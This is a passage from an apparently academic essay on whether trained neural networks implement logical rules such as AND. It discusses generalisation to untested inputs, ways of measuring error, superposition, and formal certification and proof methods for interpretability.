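If a description must predict the network's behavior on inputs outside D, the claim really seems to be about a larger set, D′. But a bigger lookup table could cover D′, and other proxies could agree with the rule there. We might then ask for predictions outside D′ as well, and continue until the claim covers every possible input, which can look like a return to the strict view.

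The reply doesn't fully answer the strict view, because it addresses scope rather than error. Suppose we test the shapes network on 5,000 of its 10,000 pairs, none of them the faulty one, and use the rule "same" to predict its answers on the rest. We will be right 4,999 times out of 5,000. The rule therefore predicts successfully beyond D, but a strict theorist would still deny that the network implements it. The strict view is one version of the full form, with ε set to zero and the choice of D left open.

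The two views differ less when we can choose D after seeing the errors. We could say that the shapes network exactly implements "same" on every pair except 17 followed by 42. The strict theorist's description is more informative because it includes the exception and so covers that pair too. If we can also remove from D any input on which the network fails, we can make any claim exact.

Pîslar and colleagues measure a claim's strength, which discourages discarding inputs by showing how many the claim leaves out. This works well when someone discards half the inputs, but the measure barely changes when they discard one pair in 10,000, which may be the pair that matters most. As with tolerance bands, it is safer to fix D, the set of inputs the claim covers, before testing, for example as "all pairs drawn from these 100 shapes".

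The inputs that somebody has tested are also distinct from the inputs that the claim covers. For the pendulum, the fuller equation justifies extending the claim beyond the tested inputs. For a trained network, that extension needs some other justification, and stating a larger D doesn't provide one.

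## Whether success on training inputs extends to new ones

A theory of what training tends to produce, or tests on new kinds of input, could justify extending a claim about a network to untested inputs. The theory so far covers only simple networks and a limited range of rules. In tests, some networks with near-perfect scores failed after a modest change in their inputs, while others gave correct answers about objects that never appeared in their training data.

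Inputs can be new in different ways, and networks fail on them for different reasons. The pair (1,0) may be missing from training even though each of its values appears in other pairs. A long problem may be possible under the training distribution but so rare that errors on it hardly affect the score. An input may also contain a value that training never included.

### Filling in the missing row

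When the row (1,0) is missing, AND and "copy the first input" both fit the training data. To see which one a network is likely to learn, it helps to write them as formulas. Let true be +1 and false be −1, and call the inputs x1 and x2. AND is then

AND = (−1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/2

If both inputs are true, this gives (−1 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1, and on the other three rows it gives −1. The formula for copying is x1.

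The degree of such a formula is the largest number of different inputs multiplied together in one term. AND has degree 2 because its formula contains the term x1x2, and copying has degree 1. Every rule has exactly one formula of this kind, so its degree is fixed.

*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* finds that some networks trained without part of the input space learn the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. To compare two functions, we start at the highest degree that appears in either one, add up each function's squared coefficients at that degree, and prefer the function with the smaller total. If the totals are equal, we compare the terms one degree lower, and so on. This procedure always selects exactly one of the functions that fit.

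To find it for AND without (1,0), we need a formula for every function that fits the other three rows. The expression (1 + x1)(1 − x2) equals 4 on the missing row, where x1 is 1 and x2 is −1, and 0 on the others. Adding a multiple of it to AND therefore changes only the answer on the missing row. Every fitting function has the form

AND + c(1 + x1 − x2 − x1x2)

for some number c. The coefficient of x1x2 is 1/2 − c, which is zero only if c is 1/2. With that value, the function is

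(−1 + x1 + x2 + x1x2)/2 + (1 + x1 − x2 − x1x2)/2 = x1

The lowest-degree function is exactly the proxy, and it wrongly answers "true" on (1,0). The same calculation works for the other rows.

| Missing row | Lowest-degree fit | Its value on that row | Reading with a cut-off at 0 | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −1 | −1 | false | true |
| (1,0) | x1 | 1 | true | false |
| (0,1) | x2 | 1 | true | false |
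| (0,0) | x1 + x2 − 1 | −3 | false | false |

If (0,0) is missing from the training inputs, the lowest-degree function that fits the other three rows is x1 + x2 − 1, with true coded as 1 and false as −1. On (0,0) it gives −3, which is an odd value for "false" but still matches AND's answer. This is partly luck, because "same as" also fits the other three rows and gives "true" on (0,0). A network that learned x1 + x2 − 1 would be right if its designers wanted AND and wrong if they wanted "same as".

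In the paper's experiment on this case, the target was the product x1x2, which is +1 when the two inputs match, and each example also had 13 irrelevant inputs. The training data omitted every example where x1 and x2 were both −1. A transformer and a simpler network both learned something very close to x1 + x2 − 1, a proxy that equals the product on the training examples but not on the omitted ones. Low degree is a kind of simplicity, and it can favour the proxy, as can the simplicity criterion for choosing a network's rule.

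### How far the result reaches

The most general proof covers random features networks, in which the hidden units have random weights and training adjusts only the output weights. It applies to rules that depend on only a few of a very large number of inputs. It also assumes that the network has a very large number of hidden units and that the function each unit applies meets a certain condition. ReLU meets only a weaker version of that condition.

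The preference arises because a random unit responds only weakly to high-degree terms. With d inputs, the typical squared coefficient of a term of degree k is proportional to 1/d^k. For 100 inputs, that is about 1/100 for x1 and 1/10,000 for x1x2. Building x1x2 from such units therefore takes larger output weights than building x1. Gradient descent, the usual method of training by small corrections, finds the fit with the smallest weights if it starts from zero.

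The paper's other proofs concern linear networks, whose output is always a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. These proofs assume that the target also has this form, that one input is frozen at one value throughout training, and that the starting weights are small. In this setting, the lowest-degree fit ignores the frozen input and uses a constant instead. For fully connected linear networks with more than two layers, the result is still a conjecture.

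For transformers, the evidence comes from experiments. The preference for the lowest-degree fit was strong in encoder-only transformers, in which each position can use information from every other position. It was weaker in ordinary multi-layer networks, which learned a mixture of that fit and the intended rule. If such a mixture is a share α of AND and a share 1 − α of copying, its output on (1,0) is (1 − α) − α, or 1 − 2α, so AND has to make up more than half of the mixture before a cut-off at 0 gives the right answer.

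Most language models use causal attention, which lets each position use only earlier ones. The paper also tested causal attention on the product of two inputs, with one of them frozen. Without explicit information about position, the product made up about half of the learned function in two of eight arrangements of the inputs and at most 15 per cent in the rest. With position information, it never made up more than 17 per cent. The preference therefore usually holds, but it can depend on where the relevant inputs are in the sequence.

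None of these proofs covers a network whose only inputs are the two that AND needs. The paper also mentions that other researchers found an exception, in which transformers trained on an AND of all their inputs did not learn the lowest-degree fit. It treats such results as boundary cases because the preference for that fit tends to return once there are enough irrelevant inputs.

There is a separate reason to expect copying from a single sigmoid unit. Under the usual loss for classification, gradient descent pushes a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin. The "true" example is at (1,1), and the "false" ones are at (−1,1) and (−1,−1). The widest-margin boundary is the vertical line x1 = 0, which is one unit from all three. The missing row is at (1,−1), on the "true" side of that line.

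### Familiar problems in new proportions

Completely withholding a row is an extreme case. Training data may include every kind of input and still contain too few examples of some kinds to affect what the network learns.

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied a rule that needs only one bit of memory. A sequence consists of instructions, each followed by a 0 or a 1. "Write" stores its digit, "ignore" has no effect, and after "read" the network must give the digit most recently written. For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 0, read", the answer is 0.

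The training sequences had 256 instructions each, of which about 80 per cent were "ignore" and 10 per cent "write". The researchers tested the networks on sparse sequences, with 98 per cent "ignore", and dense ones, with 10 per cent. Any of these sequences could have occurred in training, but some were extremely unlikely. For example, the chance that none of the 100 instructions before a "read" is a "write" is 0.9^100 in training, or about one in 38,000, but 0.99^100 in the sparse test, or about 37 per cent. A network could fail on all such cases with almost no effect on its training score.

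Transformers could appear perfect on new sequences like those in training, but they made scattered errors on both tests. Long gaps don't fully explain the errors, because the last "write" in a dense sequence is usually close by. Lack of capacity doesn't explain them either, since a two-layer transformer with suitable weights can follow the rule. Liu and colleagues trained more than 10,000 transformers with different settings. Some settings reduced the errors by orders of magnitude, but only adding the rare kinds of sequence to the training data came close to eliminating them. Even then, the researchers found errors in 19 of 25 training runs.

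LSTMs made no errors in any of 100 runs, with a twentieth of the training examples. This is probably because an LSTM carries a stored state from one step to the next, so keeping a bit for 100 steps requires the same operation as keeping it for ten. The training data were evidently enough for a suitably designed network to learn the rule. LSTMs are not better in general, though, since the earlier LSTM did poorly on hard sentences.

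The same paper reports that language models with around 10 billion parameters could do the task when it was written out in words, with rare errors that became more likely as the sequence grew. In its addition examples from May 2023, GPT-4 correctly added two eight-digit numbers but failed on two sixteen-digit ones. The researchers deliberately picked examples that caused errors, and those models are several generations old, so the examples are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

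Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, found a much larger drop in accuracy on a harder task. Each problem lists some facts about Alice, such as that she is smart, and some rules, such as "If smart, evil", then asks whether a further statement about her follows. The answer takes up to six steps to reach. The researchers first set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every problem of this kind, which proved that the network has enough capacity. They then trained BERT in the ordinary way.

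They generated the problems by two methods. In the first, they picked facts and rules at random, then worked out which statements follow. In the second, they labelled each statement true or false at random, then picked facts and rules consistent with those labels. Either method can produce every possible problem, but the two produce them in different proportions. The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent. "Modified" means that they adjusted the second method so that true statements tended to have more alternative proofs.

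| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 96.0 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.4 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, modified | 98.1 | 80.3 | 55.2 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to statistical features, properties of a problem that help predict its answer without any reasoning. One is the number of rules. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so statements are more likely to be provable when there are more rules. In the rules-first data, most problems with more than 40 rules had the answer "true". This kind of feature is hard to avoid because it comes from logic itself rather than careless data collection.

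The network trained on answers-first problems was more accurate on rules-first problems that took six steps (69.2 per cent) than on those that took two (53.0 per cent). If BERT had learned the rule but, like people, made mistakes on long chains of reasoning, its accuracy should have fallen as the chains got longer. That explanation does fit the networks trained on rules-first problems reasonably well.

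Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that BERT "has not learned to reason" is a little too sweeping. BERT doesn't seem to have learned the general procedure, but the network trained on rules-first problems still solved 96 per cent of the three-step problems generated by the other sampling method, so at least some of what it learned carried over.

### Values absent from training

BERT and the flip-flop transformers failed on inputs made entirely of familiar words and symbols. An older dispute is about inputs containing values that never occurred in training.

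Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained small networks on the identity function, which here meant returning a ten-digit binary number unchanged. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned the task easily. Marcus then trained networks only on the even numbers, which end in 0. Given ten ones, these networks returned nine ones followed by a zero. Changing the learning rate, the number of hidden units or layers, or the order of the examples didn't help. In informal tests on a similar problem, adults consistently expected the output to match the input.

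Marcus explains the failure by how the weights change. Each weight changes in proportion to the activity of the unit that feeds into it. If the last input is always 0, the weights leading from it never change, so they keep their random starting values. The weights leading into each output unit also change independently of the other outputs, so learning to copy the other nine digits does not help the last output unit. The correct answer for that unit was 0 in every training example, so always outputting 0 fits the examples perfectly.

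The preference for low degree predicts the same answer. If the last input never varies, the formula that returns its value has degree 1, while a constant has degree 0. Marcus's networks weren't linear, so the proofs for frozen inputs don't apply to them directly, but the behaviour is the same. He also points out that the network's answer isn't wrong in any absolute sense, because it is consistent with the data.

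Marcus counts an input as part of the "training space" if each of its values appeared somewhere in the training set, even if the combination is new. Odd binary numbers are outside the training space in this experiment because no training example ended in 1. The missing row for AND, (1,0), is inside it because the first input was 1 in (1,1) and the second was 0 in (0,0). Marcus argued that the standard networks of the time couldn't extend a rule like identity outside the training space, but he left open how well they do inside it.

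Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, accept his point for networks in which each object or property has its own input unit, but not for networks in general. They represented each object by a random list of ten numbers, so every input unit was active for every object and all the weights could change. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units then learned to judge whether two objects were the same. Its accuracy on objects that had not appeared in training rose above chance almost immediately and became nearly perfect after 1,000 or more training examples.

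A network trained only on "same" and "different" also succeeded on the two-pairs task, without any training on pairs of pairs. These results refute the claim that a network needs a built-in operation for comparing symbols before it can extend "same" to new objects. But the results come from the best training settings found in a wide search, so they don't show what such networks usually learn.

A network could also pass the test by answering "same" whenever two lists are roughly equal, because two different random lists of ten numbers are almost never close together. To rule this out, the test would have to include pairs of lists that differ very slightly. Geiger and colleagues are fairly cautious, writing that the networks learned equality "or at least how to simulate that relation with near perfect accuracy".

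### A missing rule or an unreadable input

The disagreement between these two papers affects how to interpret any failure on a new input. The network may lack the rule, or it may have the rule but encode the input incorrectly before applying it.

Suppose a network decides in two stages whether two objects are the same. An input layer turns each object into a code of ten numbers, and the later layers compare the codes. Each object has one input unit for the left position and another for the right, and the weights from each unit determine the object's code in that position. Training makes each familiar object's left and right codes match. A new object's weights still have their random starting values, so its two codes differ. If the new object appears on both sides, the later layers correctly detect that the codes differ, and the network wrongly answers "different".

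We can test this by copying the new object's left weights to its right side and running the network again. If the network now answers "same" and does equally well on other new objects, the later layers already had a general comparison, and the original error was an encoding failure. If the answers stay wrong even though the codes match, the comparison works only for familiar codes, which is a rule failure.

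In a larger network, repairing the code by hand may be impossible. Researchers could instead train only the input weights for the new object, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and then test the rule. Training those weights on the rule's own answers would be risky, because the input layer might learn to compensate for errors in the rest of the network. For example, if the input layer turned (1,0) into (0,0), the copying unit would give AND's answer on every row without computing AND. Training the new codes on a separate task, such as naming the object's colour, is safer. Geiger and colleagues did something similar when they trained the codes for their objects on unrelated yes-or-no properties before training the network on "same". Networks given those codes learned faster.

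Encoding is an unlikely explanation for the BERT and flip-flop failures, since those networks had plenty of training on every word and symbol in the tests. It might explain the failure on odd numbers in Marcus's experiment, because the last digit's input weights never changed. In a further experiment, Marcus trained a network on identity for all ten digits, which gave it experience with a final 1, and then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only. It still failed to reverse odd numbers, so familiarity with the input wasn't enough. In reversal, the last digit of the input becomes the first digit of the output, which was always 0 in this phase of training. The network apparently learned a separate function for each output digit instead of one rule for all ten positions.

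The way a network gives its answer can cause a similar problem. A network that chooses from a fixed list can't name an object that isn't on the list, even if it has computed which object comes next. Geiger and colleagues avoided this in a task with sequences of the form A, B, A. Their network output a list of numbers, and they took the object whose code was nearest to those numbers as its answer. This let the network answer with objects it had never had to produce in training.

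### Designing a fair test

A fair test needs inputs on which the intended rule and the likely proxies give different answers. For AND and copying the first input, the only such input is (1,0). In larger tasks, these inputs have to be chosen deliberately, because a random sample of new logic problems would mostly repeat the link between having many rules and the answer "true". Zhang and colleagues produced a version of their data in which, for problems with up to 80 rules, the number of rules barely helped predict the answer. But they argue that there are countless other statistical features, and that removing them all jointly would take a lot of computation.

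Harding and Sharadin's method of changing something irrelevant in the input also works here. We can add rules about adjectives that have no bearing on the question, which leaves the right answer unchanged. If BERT's answer often switches from "false" to "true", it is probably basing its answer on the number of rules. This result would be more informative than a low score, because it would identify a proxy and not only show that the network made mistakes.

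The test should also include controls for other explanations of failure. Zhang and colleagues, for example, built weights by hand to show that BERT could represent the solution. A simple task with the same new words or objects can show whether the network encodes them correctly. Because chance affects training, one network isn't enough to judge a design. Liu and colleagues trained at least 25 transformers for each setting, differing only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. Error rates varied widely between these transformers, and even between stages of a single training run.

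A correct answer on a new input doesn't prove that a network has learned a general rule. Marcus trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Susan". After "John blickets", with a verb that wasn't in its training data, the network predicted Mary and Susan about equally, as a person might. Marcus then trained it further on "John blickets Susan". This strengthened its prediction of Susan but weakened its prediction of Mary, although learning that John can blicket Susan is no reason to doubt that he can blicket Mary. The network's first answer therefore didn't come from a general rule about which words can follow a verb.

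Large language models are harder to test because researchers often don't know what was in the training data, so they may misjudge how rare or common a test problem was in it. Training a smaller network from scratch avoids this uncertainty, but the results may not apply to the larger model.

### What result would settle the dispute

For a rule with few inputs, we can test every row of the truth table. If the copying unit answers "true" on (1,0), it doesn't compute AND on all four rows. Everyone can agree on that but may still disagree about whether that row counts and whether the answer is a mistake.

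When a rule has too many inputs to test, correct answers alone can't prove that a network computes it exactly, though one confirmed error refutes the claim. An analysis of the weights could provide a proof, but trained networks rarely have weights as simple as those in the small example Geiger and colleagues give for lists of two numbers. Their example compares the lists in the same way that the first layer of the ReLU network for the two-pairs task compares two inputs. The units add up to zero if the lists are identical and to a positive number if they differ, so a cut-off at zero gives the right answer for every possible pair, including the nearly identical pairs that random testing would almost never produce.

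Without a proof, the best evidence that a network computes a rule would be success on inputs where the rule and every proposed proxy give different answers, after controls have shown that the network encodes those inputs correctly. The evidence would be stronger if the network also succeeded when researchers changed the length, vocabulary and proportions of the problems. BERT fell short when only the proportions changed. The same/different networks passed a demanding test with new objects, and a sensible next test would use pairs that differ only slightly.

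## How much error is allowed, and how it is measured

Suppose a vault should open only when two keyholders both turn their keys, so its lock has to compute AND. In one use out of a hundred, only the first keyholder turns a key, which is the input (1,0). A lock that copies its first input is wrong only in that case, so it scores 99 per cent. A lock that computes AND but randomly reverses one answer in a hundred also scores 99 per cent. If we allow an average error of 1 per cent, we have to accept both locks.

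### Two locks with the same score

A thief who has stolen the first key can open the copying lock every time, but the noisy lock on only about one attempt in a hundred. If the thief can keep trying, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of opening the noisy lock. If (1,0) rises from 1 per cent of inputs to 50 per cent, the copying lock's score falls to 50 per cent, while the noisy lock's stays at 99 per cent.

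The locks differ in their highest error rate on any row of the truth table, which is 1 per cent for the noisy lock and 100 per cent for the copying lock. Taking the worst single output instead of the average wouldn't distinguish them, because each lock sometimes gives a completely wrong answer. If we are allowed to set the inputs, one of the definitions from Beckers and colleagues uses the highest row error rate, since it averages over chance conditions and then takes the worst intervention.

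A list of the wrong answers also helps tell the two locks apart. In 300 random tests, we would expect about three errors from either lock. The copying lock's errors would all be on (1,0). Only one in a hundred of the noisy lock's errors is on that row, so the chance that all three of its errors would be there is one in a million.

This works because AND has four rows and we know how to sort the errors. With a larger rule, testing may not find any errors to sort. The network that confuses shape 17 with shape 42 is wrong on one pair in 10,000, and 10,000 random tests have a 37 per cent chance of missing that pair. If they miss it, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the error rate is below about 0.03 per cent.

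### An exact network that a small error breaks

A network can also make no errors on clean inputs and still fail very close to them. The ReLU network for the two-pairs task computes |A − B| − 0.99(A + B), where A and B are 0 for a pair that matches and 1 for a pair that differs, and a positive result means "unlike". If the first pair differs and noise makes B a small number b instead of 0, the result is 0.01 − 1.99b. This turns negative once b exceeds 0.01/1.99, so an error of just over 0.005 in one input is enough to change "unlike" to "alike". If both pairs match, the same noise makes the result 0.01b, so any b above zero changes "alike" to "unlike".

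We would avoid most of this by replacing 0.99 with 1/3 in the weights and counting only results above 1/3 as "unlike". If one pair differs, the result is 2/3 − 4b/3, which stays above the cut-off until b reaches 0.25. If both match, the result is 2b/3, which stays below the cut-off until b reaches 0.5. Both versions are right on all 16 clean inputs, so we can't use average or worst-case error on those inputs to determine which is safer with a noisy sensor.

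Here the choice of inputs matters more than the choice between average and worst-case error, because either measure would reveal the problem if we included noisy inputs. For example, if b is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.1, the original network is wrong about 95 per cent of the time when one pair differs.

### Many ANDs in shared units

Some networks may have small internal errors because they use the same units for many computations. Researchers call a true/false property of the input, such as "written in French", a feature. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions (usually one per unit). The features' signals then overlap, so reading one also picks up a little of the others.

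In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues asked how few units a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of features. The obvious design gives each pair its own unit, which computes ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). With 1,000 features, this takes 499,500 units.

The design shares units between pairs of features. Each unit reads a random subset of the features, counts how many are true, subtracts 1, and replaces a negative result with 0, so it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are true. We find the AND of a pair by averaging the outputs of all the units that read both features.

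Suppose 20 units read both "French" and "about law".

| True features | Outputs of the 20 units | Average | AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, and nothing else | all 1 | 1 | true |
| Both, and one other that two of the units read | eighteen 1s and two 2s | 1.1 | true |
| "French", and one other that two of the units read | two 1s and eighteen 0s | 0.1 | false |
| "French", and ten others, each read by a different two of the units | all 1 | 1 | false |

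The last row shows why this design needs sparse inputs (inputs with only a few true features). When eleven features are true, an input with "French" but not "about law" gives the same average as an input with both.

Hänni and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for sparse inputs, those with at most s true features. For a fixed s and tolerance ε, if the total number of features, m, is large enough, some network of this design has every average within ε of the correct 0 or 1, for every pair and every sparse input. With d units, the error is at most roughly proportional to log⁴m/√d. Reaching a tolerance of ε therefore takes a number of units roughly proportional to log⁸m/ε², so halving ε takes about four times as many units.

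The savings may appear only in enormous networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that log⁸m is about 25 billion for a million features, using base-2 logarithms. That is about a twentieth of the 500 billion or so pairs those features make, but with ε at 0.1, dividing by ε² raises the figure to 2.5 trillion units, which is more than one per pair. The formula omits a constant factor, so this is not a real estimate of size, but it does show that we can't tell from the theorem alone whether the design would help in a network of practical size.

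Errors can also grow when one layer's results feed into the next. Hänni and colleagues add layers that shrink these errors, much as logic gates restore noisy voltages. The guarantee for the resulting deep network is weaker because it covers all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs instead of every one. They also show that getting the right answer at a cut-off is not enough inside a network, because two features can each fall on the correct side for every input but by very small margins. The margins can be so small that, even after one more layer, no cut-off can separate the inputs where both features are true from the rest.

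Networks with shared units can sometimes compute exact answers. Shi and colleagues describe a construction from *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) that computes a chosen list of ANDs exactly after a cut-off at 0.5. The construction can be chained to any depth without accumulating errors. Its basic form allows at most two features to be true at a time.

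Sharing changes how errors are distributed, because one unlucky overlap can make many outputs wrong at once. Suppose a layer computes a million ANDs, and one input in 1,000 makes 5,000 of them wrong while the other inputs cause no errors. The average is five errors per input, but all the outputs are right at once for 99.9 per cent of inputs. If the errors were independent, with the same average, all the outputs would be right for less than 1 per cent of inputs. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for one layer with random feature directions and random sparse inputs. Making the expected number of errors negligible can take more dimensions than making all the outputs right with high probability, because rare cases can produce many errors at once.

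It is less clear whether ordinary training produces such designs. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a small network trained on the all-pairs AND task. The network spreads each computation widely, which reduces the error, and it uses this circuit only when the inputs are sparse enough.

The error measure used in training also seems to affect how errors are distributed across inputs. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which a network with 50 hidden units had to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half the inputs and ignored the rest, whereas minimising a higher power of the error spread the errors almost evenly.

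A small calculation shows why this can happen. If half the outputs have an error of 1 and half have none, the average is 0.5 whatever power we use. If every output has an error of 0.8, the average is 0.64 for squares but 0.41 for fourth powers. Ignoring half the inputs therefore gives the lower average with squares, while sharing the error gives the lower average with fourth powers. As the power rises, the largest error counts for more, so the measure moves towards worst-case error. These outputs were continuous numbers, though, and a network trained on logical rules might behave differently.

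Being able to read an AND accurately from a layer doesn't show that the network uses that AND. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already lets you read every pairwise AND to within a small error.

### Certifying a circuit across a neighbourhood

These constructions come with proofs, but a trained network doesn't. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used software for proving facts about networks to find circuits with guaranteed error limits. They start with a few chosen inputs and a radius r. The neighbourhood Z contains every input whose values are all within r of the values in one of the chosen inputs. If G is the full network and C is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at constant values, the circuit is input-robust with tolerance δ (delta) when

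|C(z) − G(z)| ≤ δ for every z in Z

For the networks that classify images, the output compared is the score for the correct class.

Z contains infinitely many inputs, so nobody can test them all. Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full network, making one network that feeds the same input to both and outputs both scores. A program called a verifier then calculates limits on how far apart the scores can be for any input in Z. The basic idea is to calculate with ranges instead of single numbers. For the sigmoid AND unit with weights of 10 and 10 and a bias of −15, two inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 always give a total between 3 and 7. If the limits are too loose to show whether the scores stay within the allowed error, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases, for up to 45 seconds in these experiments.

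The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and tries deleting its components one at a time. One version keeps a deletion if the remaining circuit stays within δ on three sample images. The other keeps it only if there is a proof that the circuit stays within δ throughout the neighbourhood of those images. The verifier then checks the circuits from both versions.

| Network's task | Components | Size from samples | Within δ throughout Z | Certified size | Within δ throughout Z | Time to certify |
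|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| Steering on a runway (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The sizes and times are averages over at least 100 circuits per task. The percentages leave out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the verifier ran out of time checking a sample-based circuit. A filter is a component that detects a pattern across an image.

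The 100 per cent figures are expected, because the second method deletes nothing without a proof. The more interesting result is that the proofs required only slightly larger circuits. The comparison is also a rather weak test of sampling, since three images are a very small sample. A search for the worst nearby inputs might find many of the failures with less computation than a proof. Still, most circuits that passed on the original images exceeded the tolerance after some almost invisible change to them.

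The results depend heavily on the radius. For handwritten digits, 46 per cent of the sample-based circuits stayed within tolerance at a radius of 0.005, 19.2 per cent at 0.01 and none at 0.05. At 0.05, the certified circuits contained almost 29 of the 31 neurons on average, so they were hardly simpler than the whole network.

The choice of output measure matters just as much. A large change in a score may leave the network's answer the same, because the correct class may still have the highest score. When Hadad and colleagues instead required the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up, 73 per cent of the sample-based digit circuits passed. The sample-based circuits averaged about 5 neurons, compared with 12 for the certified ones, so the sizes were no longer similar. When they allowed no score to change by more than 4, only 6 per cent passed.

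Certification took roughly 2,000 to 18,000 times as long as sampling. The digit network has only 10,479 weights, and exact verification can become extremely slow as networks grow. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

A certificate of this kind, like a faithfulness score, compares a circuit with its network, so a certified circuit for the copying lock can still open with only the first key. To certify that the network follows the rule, we would have to compare its output with AND throughout a neighbourhood of each of the four rows.

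### Proving a lower bound on accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a network with the intended rule on every possible input. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The trained networks give each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and copy the most heavily weighted number to the output.

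There are about 16.8 million possible sequences, few enough to run them all, and the networks were right on an average of 99.92 per cent. Gross and colleagues wanted to know how much of this accuracy they could prove with less work than running every sequence, by using an explanation of how the networks operate. Each proof combines a calculation on the weights with an argument that the calculated value can never exceed the true accuracy.

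| Method of proof | Approximate number of arithmetic operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to avoid checking every set of three | 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle method relies on a theorem about this type of network. For example, a network must be right on (5,40,12,9) if it is right on a set of simpler sequences that includes (5,40,5,9) and (12,40,12,9). The method that needs the least computation replaces many individual checks with a worst-case assumption. Where the explanation doesn't determine what a part of the network does, the proof assumes that part takes the values that would reduce the network's accuracy the most.

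The resulting bound can be far too pessimistic because these worst cases may contradict each other. Suppose one part of a network contributes y and another contributes −y, where y is 0 or 1. Their sum is always 0, but adding the lowest value of each part gives 0 + (−1) = −1, which would need y to be both 0 and 1. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by separating the average of a term from its variation. Without that step, the 70.2 per cent bound fell to 34.9 per cent.

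Running the networks on all the sequences gave an accuracy of 99.92 per cent, so the 70.2 per cent bound means that this explanation, combined with this method of proof, accounts for only part of their accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together. A better explanation should give a higher bound for the same amount of calculation, or the same bound for less.

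When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the network separately, each approximation was close, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the bound useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up, and suggest that future work might settle for guarantees about typical cases.

Later work extended the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used it to compare explanations of networks trained on group operations, which are rules for combining elements such as rearrangements of a set of objects. The paper's own explanation gave higher bounds with shorter proofs than earlier explanations did. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) explores whether the explanation could come automatically from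 a crosscoder, a separate model that describes a network's activity using a small number of active features at a time. It leaves constructing a formal proof to future work.

These proofs use worst-case reasoning, but they bound average accuracy. A proof that a lock is right on at least 99 per cent of inputs would still hold for the copying lock. To exclude that lock, we would need a separate bound for each row.

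### Which measure each view needs

On the strict view, the error on the final answer has to be zero for every input the claim covers, so both locks fail, and a network with 99.99 per cent accuracy doesn't implement the rule. Certification is useful here if it shows that the answer never changes, but a proof that a score changes by no more than 2 may not be enough.

Anyone who tolerates some error needs to measure the error rate for each kind of input and the size of any error in the graded output. An overall average is too lenient because the copying lock would pass. Allowing no wrong answers would rule out the noisy lock and every physical gate that ever fails, which is too strict. A limit of 1 per cent on each row accepts the noisy lock and rejects the copying lock, as most people with this view would seem to want.

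If errors are failures to follow a rule that the network has, their pattern matters more than their number. Random reversals on every row of the truth table look like failures to follow AND. If a lock always gives the wrong answer on (1,0), a low error rate can't show that it has AND, and we would need other evidence.

If we treat claims as holding only for stated inputs and purposes, any of these measures is acceptable as long as we state which one we used. For example, "99 per cent accurate at AND" is incomplete until we add that (1,0) makes up 1 per cent of the inputs.

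These differences disappear when a network is right on every row with a wide margin for noise. When the measures disagree, the right one to use depends on how much harm the errors do and how the inputs arise, which more tests of the same kind won't show. If the inputs keep arriving in the same proportions and every mistake does the same harm, average error is the right measure, and the two locks are equally good. If a thief can choose the input, the error rate on the worst row matters much more.

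For a unit inside a larger network, experiments can help decide which error measure to use. Researchers could score several candidate units with each measure, put each unit into the larger network, and see which measure best predicts the larger network's mistakes. The two versions of the ReLU network are equally accurate on clean inputs, but they would probably perform very differently in this test if the inputs were noisy.

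## Whether internal evidence singles out one rule

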